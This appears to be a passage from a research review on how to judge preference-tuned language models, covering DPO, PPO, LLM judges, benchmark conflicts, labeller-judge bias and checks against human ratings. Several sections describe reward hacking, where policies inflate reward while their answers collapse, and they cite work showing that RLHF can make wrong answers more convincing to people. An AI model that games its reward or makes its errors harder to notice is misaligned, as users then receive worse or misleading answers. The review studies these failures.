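It is unclear which of these results DPO would resemble. Using a reward model to choose the best and worst of several samples is similar to best-of-*n*, where a difference in lineage did no harm, because both select from a fixed set of answers. But DPO then changes the policy, as PPO does. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly prefer answers from their own base model. When all the answers come from one policy, this preference cannot directly decide between them, but it may still favour those closest in style to the reward model's base model.

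In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary and robust reward models had the same base model and were used with the same policy base model, so a mismatch in lineage cannot explain the difference between them. A mismatch could still reduce the benefit for a developer who downloaded RRM and used it to choose pairs for a Llama or Qwen policy. Malik and colleagues recommend adopting a good reward model's training recipe rather than the finished model. Developers can follow this advice with RRM because they can build its extra pairs for a reward model of any lineage.

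## Whether higher scores mean better alignment

Alignment covers several qualities, and a policy can improve in one while getting worse in another. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) start from the principle, popularised by Anthropic, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They measure helpfulness by instruction following, honesty by world knowledge, and harmlessness by safety. They count one model as better aligned than another only if it does better on all three.

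By this standard, a policy that follows instructions better but refuses fewer dangerous requests is not better aligned. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that world knowledge is an imperfect measure of honesty, since a model can learn a fact and still write something false. A developer applying DPO to a working chat model will also want to know whether people prefer the new answers, and whether the model is still as good at subjects such as maths and coding.

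| Quality | Direct check | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | People compare answers | LLM judge instead of people | LLM judge instead of people |
| Truthfulness | Questions with known answers | Partly, in maths, reasoning and coding | Only if the judge notices an error |
| Safety | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that look similar | No category | No separate score |
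| Instruction following | Constraints that a program can verify | Partly, in second-turn rewrites | Only as part of the overall verdict |
| Retained ability | Exams before and after training | 30 questions on reasoning, maths and coding | Very little |

Both benchmarks are mainly indirect estimates of human preference. A higher score is evidence of the other qualities only to the extent that the judge's preferences depend on them.

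### One policy, seven sets of prompts

A score estimates preference only for the prompts in its benchmark. Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO, their method for correcting suspect labels during training, on seven sets of prompts. They trained on UltraFeedback without flipping any extra labels and compared each policy with one trained by ordinary DPO. A Skywork reward model judged every comparison, including those on MT-Bench, where its judgments replaced the usual grades from 1 to 10. The table gives PLC-DPO's win rates in percent.

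| Prompts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 55.03 | 60.68 | 58.14 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 57.70 | 61.24 | 61.37 |
| UltraFeedback | 52.48 | 56.83 | 58.80 |
| Evol-Instruct | 58.82 | 56.58 | 62.98 |
| Vicuna | 66.88 | 77.50 | 76.88 |
| MT-Bench | 42.50 | 53.12 | 59.38 |
| HH-RLHF | 45.78 | 50.06 | 65.40 |

The smallest policy beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but loses on MT-Bench and HH-RLHF. The MT-Bench loss could be due to chance, because 80 questions give a 95% interval of about ±11 points. The HH-RLHF loss is less likely to be chance, because the 805 prompts used here give an interval of ±3.5 points. The 12-point gap between HH-RLHF and AlpacaEval 2 is far too large to be sampling error. Both benchmarks use the same policy, opponent and judge, so the difference in prompts is the likely cause.

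The choice of benchmark can also reverse the ranking of methods. Among the nine methods that Cho and colleagues trained on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, label smoothing had the highest win rate on MT-Bench (55.0%) and the lowest on AlpacaEval 2 (44.8%). PLC-DPO ranked last on MT-Bench and first on AlpacaEval 2. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results, is about −0.5 for this model and about 0.6 and 0.7 for the two larger ones. The largest PLC-DPO policy also beats DPO on all seven evaluation sets. The conflict may therefore be limited to small models, or it may partly reflect noise in MT-Bench.

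Some of the variation has no obvious explanation. The two versions of AlpacaEval use the same 805 prompts and normally differ in their baseline and judge. Cho and colleagues replaced both, so the two rows should match, but they differ by up to 3 points in the table and by 5 points for label smoothing on the largest model.

Random seeds also affect win rates. In a separate test, Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three seeds and compared all three policies with the first. The average win rate was 47.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 41.3% on Vicuna. If the first policy counts as 50% against itself, the other two averaged about 37% on Vicuna, although only the seed differed. Comparing a method with a single DPO run can therefore make the method look much better or worse than it is.

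A win over DPO also doesn't mean that training improved the model. When Cho and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF, every method's results eventually got worse, which they attribute to the dataset's answers being worse than what the starting model already wrote. On prompts from the same dataset, PLC-DPO was the only method whose best checkpoint earned a higher reward than the starting model. Yet ROPO and rDPO beat DPO in 53.1% and 52.0% of comparisons across the study's benchmarks. A developer who saw only those win rates might adopt a model that was worse than the one before training.

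### The same policy under another judge

A method that wins under one judge can lose under another. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. Their reinforcement learning method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model would have to change to move an answer's score from one side of its group's average to the other. If a small change would be enough, the method reduces or even reverses the answer's influence on the policy.

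A Skywork reward model labelled about 116,000 pairs of summaries, and Ono and colleagues trained a smaller reward model on those labels to guide the policy. Skywork then judged the policy's summaries against human-written ones. Ono and colleagues also had two other models judge the same checkpoints, to see how much the result depended on Skywork. The table includes three rival methods. One of them, Dr.GRPO, is a variant of GRPO with no special protection against errors in the reward model. Dashes mark unreported combinations.

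| Method | Skywork | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 43.7% | 78.5% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 25.1% | – |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 21.9% | – |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 28.6% |

The SignCert-PO policy's summaries score better than human-written ones under the Skywork judge but worse under the Gemma judge. The methods rank in the same order under both judges, and SignCert-PO leads AdvPO by 13.0 points under Skywork and 18.6 under Gemma. The comparison between methods therefore depends less on the choice of judge than the comparison with people does.

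Skywork was both labeller and judge, which could explain the drop from 60.0% to 43.7%. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's hyperparameters by its win rate under Skywork, which favours settings that suit this judge. But GPT-4.1 Nano, which took no part in labelling or tuning for these policies, gave SignCert-PO the highest win rate of all. The judges may differ in how highly they rate the human-written summaries. Inflated scores would produce the same pattern, so this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

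In a similar check, Cho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare answers from their 7-billion-parameter policies on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and the 80 Vicuna questions. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was 56.75%, compared with 61.37% under Skywork on all 805 prompts. With 200 prompts the interval is about ±7 points, so 56.75% is only just compatible with no difference between the methods. PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO shrank from 2.4 points under Skywork to 0.25 under Claude.

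Claude also graded each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 10. PLC-DPO averaged 5.80 on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.90 on Vicuna, compared with 5.59 and 6.60 for DPO. These grades are evidence that PLC-DPO improves on DPO, but the improvement appears modest. The check did not cover the smallest policy or the MT-Bench and HH-RLHF prompts, so it does not help explain the conflicting scores.

### When the labels and the judge share a bias

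GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, and GPT-4 models are also the standard judges for MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. If the labeler and the judges both give higher ratings to answers with numbered lists, a DPO policy trained on UltraFeedback will write more lists and score higher on these benchmarks as a result.

The earlier example of best-worst pairs shows how large the effect can be. The highest- and lowest-scored of five answers differed, on average, by 1.64 in quality and by another 1.64 in the labeller's error. A judge whose errors are unrelated to the labeller's would measure the true gap of 1.64, while the labeller itself would measure 3.29. A judge whose errors are the same size as the labeller's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them would measure about 2.5, or one and a half times the true gap.

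These figures describe the training pairs. The policy inherits mainly the labeller's consistent tastes, and a judge with the same tastes rewards them again.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) measured a related effect in models trained partly on text from one language model. This text made up between 10% and 70% of a training set of 30,000 examples, and the rest was either handwritten or came from several other models. After supervised fine-tuning, a related judge favoured the trained model more strongly as the share of this text increased. There was no clear safe level, and *Preference Leakage* warns that even a small share can bias the result and be hard to detect.

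This evidence applies most directly to datasets such as the Olmo 3 pairs, in which a large Qwen model wrote many of the chosen answers, so a Qwen model would be a poor judge of a policy trained on them. With on-policy pairs, the policy writes both answers and the labeller only judges them. The policy may still learn the labeller's preferences, but it has no text from the labeller to imitate, so the effect could be smaller. The mixing experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it does not measure this case.

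A judge from an unrelated model family reduces the risk. In the experiment by Ono and colleagues, the judge was Gemma, and neither the policy nor any of the reward models came from its family. But unrelated models can still share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

### Style, facts and safety

Feuer and colleagues tested what a judge rewards on Arena-Hard by changing one property of a model's answers at a time and scoring them again. The answers came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO. For one version, the researchers changed an important fact in each answer by hand. For the others, they instructed GPT-4o-mini to change the style but keep every factual claim. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers.

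| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

An irritating tone lowered the model's score over seven times as much as a false statement did. Some of this difference is reasonable, since sarcasm affects a whole answer while one wrong fact may leave the rest useful. A small judge may also have missed errors that a stronger one would catch. But the error would often harm a user who acts on the answer more than the tone would. Length control would offset some of the penalty for brevity on AlpacaEval 2, but it would not increase the penalty for the wrong fact.

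In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues asked judges for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across the models they tested, the correlation between the style score and the overall score averaged 0.999 over four judges. The average correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. They conclude that judges give style far more weight than the instructions suggest.

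The correlations don't support such a strong conclusion. The models ranged from a 125-million-parameter model to versions of GPT-4, and stronger models tend to do better on every criterion. The judge also gave all its verdicts together, so its overall assessment of an answer may have influenced the style score rather than the reverse. The altered answers are better evidence because only one property changed at a time.

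Feuer and colleagues also compared benchmark rankings for eight leading models. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. Its correlations with LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, were only 0.51 and 0.40. But with eight models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.9, which is too wide to establish how weak the relationship is.

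People's votes also correlated only loosely with the tests (0.65 for LiveBench and 0.68 for HELM), so a judge that reproduced human votes perfectly would still be an unreliable guide to knowledge and reasoning. Some of the gap between judge scores and test results comes from people's preferences, and replacing the judge with human volunteers would not remove that part.

Feuer and colleagues built a broader test, SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. It contains 152,380 test items, each with a known answer, compared with 500 questions in Arena-Hard. They report that judge preferences did not correlate with any of the three qualities. The amount and variety of data in supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, were the best predictors of a good SOS-Bench result.

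DPO can still change such qualities. In Malik and colleagues' results, DPO raised Tulu 3 8B's average on nine tasks by about six points. That gain came from one dataset, though, and a policy trained on another might lose ability while its AlpacaEval 2 score rose. Detecting such a loss requires running the tests before and after training.

None of these comparisons involved a robust reward model that chose pairs for DPO. Liu and colleagues evaluated their RRM policies on two benchmarks that barely test safety, even though RRM's added pairs can mark an unsafe answer as chosen. RRM's higher accuracy on RewardBench's Safety pairs is encouraging, but it measures the reward model rather than the policy.

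### When the reward rises and the benchmark falls

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 are better at detecting serious damage. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over the UltraFeedback prompts. With an ordinary reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's answers became almost worthless. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates against the starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

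| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Fu and colleagues propose PAR, which subtracts the reward of a reference answer from the reward of the policy's answer and passes the difference through the logistic function. The resulting reward cannot exceed 1, so the policy gains little from raising an already high score.

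The ODIN reward model is supposed to ignore length, yet the policy trained with it produced the longest answers of all. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a DPO policy trained on pairs chosen by ODIN produced short answers and did well on both benchmarks. The base models and training data differed, but the main reason for the different results may be that PPO gives a policy more opportunity than DPO to exploit errors in the reward.

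Larger models were not always safer. When Fu and colleagues used PPO on dialogue data, the win rate of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy fell to zero and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy also collapsed, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved steadily under the same ordinary reward. Fu and colleagues found DPO simple and effective on these data.

The results were similar for summaries of Reddit posts. The Dr.GRPO policy trained by Ono and colleagues reached a win rate of 55.8%, as measured by Skywork, but finished training at 21.0%, even though the reward it was trained on kept rising. DPO's win rate fell much less, from a peak of 52.3% to 49.2%. Another policy, trained with a group of reward models and a penalty for disagreement among them, produced a summary consisting mostly of the word "help".

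Failures of this kind are obvious to almost any reader, and the judges caught them. A sharp fall in score is therefore a reliable warning, but a rise is harder to interpret because a policy can also learn to make its errors harder to notice. Fu and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, as evidence that RLHF can make incorrect answers more convincing. If these answers convince people, asking people which answers they prefer won't expose the errors either.

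### Checks against human judgement

LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench questions. Fu and colleagues found a similar result with a newer judge, GPT-5-nano. It and two of the researchers judged the same 200 pairs of answers, which came from a PPO policy trained with PAR and its starting model.

| Judge | Policy's win rate | Agreement with GPT-5-nano |
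|---|---|---|
| First author-annotator | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| Second author-annotator | 71.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% | – |

The two people agreed on 78% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 between them and 0.45 between either of them and the judge, GPT-5-nano. The judge disagreed with each person on about a quarter of the pairs, but its overall win rate was within 3 points of theirs because disagreements in opposite directions cancelled out. A benchmark average can therefore be more accurate than the judge's individual verdicts.

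This is good evidence that the PAR policy really improved, although the annotators were authors of the study, and the sample covered policies from every stage of training under a method that prevented collapse. Errors cancel only if they are unrelated to the difference between the policies. If one policy writes much longer answers and the judge likes length, the errors all favour that policy.

High correlation with human votes also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can compare two similar models correctly. Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 closely matches Chatbot Arena, which is a strong argument for the benchmark, but the models on those leaderboards differ greatly in ability. Two DPO policies trained from the same model may differ mainly in style, so a judge that ranks nearly all the leaderboard models correctly could still choose the wrong one of the two.

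Few human evaluations compare DPO policies trained to withstand noisy labels. Wang and colleagues' evaluation of UDPO is one, but it used only 100 prompts, too few to confirm a five-point lead. Distinguishing a difference of that size from sampling error would take about 700 prompts per policy if the results were independent, or somewhat fewer if both policies answered the same prompts. This would be expensive, but would cost far less than labelling a new training set.

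The strongest argument for length-robust reward models may be that they save people time. Liu and colleagues' RRM policy produced answers that were on average 693 characters shorter than those of the policy trained with an ordinary reward model. At six characters per word, that is about 115 words, or half a minute of reading per answer. The 63% penalty for compressed answers in Feuer and colleagues' experiment suggests that a raw win rate can badly understate the value of this saving, although answers cut to the minimum may also be harder to read. Whether users benefit from the RRM policy's shorter answers depends on whether those answers are equally correct and complete, and the only evidence of that from AlpacaEval 2 is the judge's overall verdict.
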